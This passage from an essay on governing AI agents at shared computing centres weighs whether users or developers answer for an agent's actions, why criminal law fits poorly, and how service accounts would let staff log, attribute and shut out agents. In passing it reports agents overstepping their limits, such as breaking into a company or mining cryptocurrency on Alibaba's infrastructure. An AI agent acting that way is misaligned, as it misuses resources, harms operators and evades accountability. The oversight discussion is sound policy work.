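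### Who answers for an agent

If the account holder is responsible, a centre can suspend someone without deciding what an agent intended. Users also have a reason to limit what their agents can do. But a user may know little about how an agent will behave, whereas its developer has tested it and can change it. Shavell's reasoning about knowledge and liability implies that the developer should bear some responsibility, particularly when a user has followed the instructions and the agent still does something nobody asked for.

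Criminal law fits such cases poorly. The court that upheld Robert Tappan Morris's conviction required proof that he had meant to enter computers without permission, and a researcher whose agent breaks into a company may have had no such intent. TechRound, citing Forbes, points out that laws against hijacking computers for mining cover unauthorised use, but ROME was running on Alibaba's own infrastructure. A dishonest user could also mine deliberately and blame the agent.

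Logs would help settle such disputes, but an agent that works through its user's account leaves records under the user's name. TACC already issues "service accounts" for shared software, each with a named manager and a project leader who must monitor its use. If every agent had an account like this, staff could see which commands came from the agent, hold the account's manager responsible, and shut the agent out without locking out the researcher.
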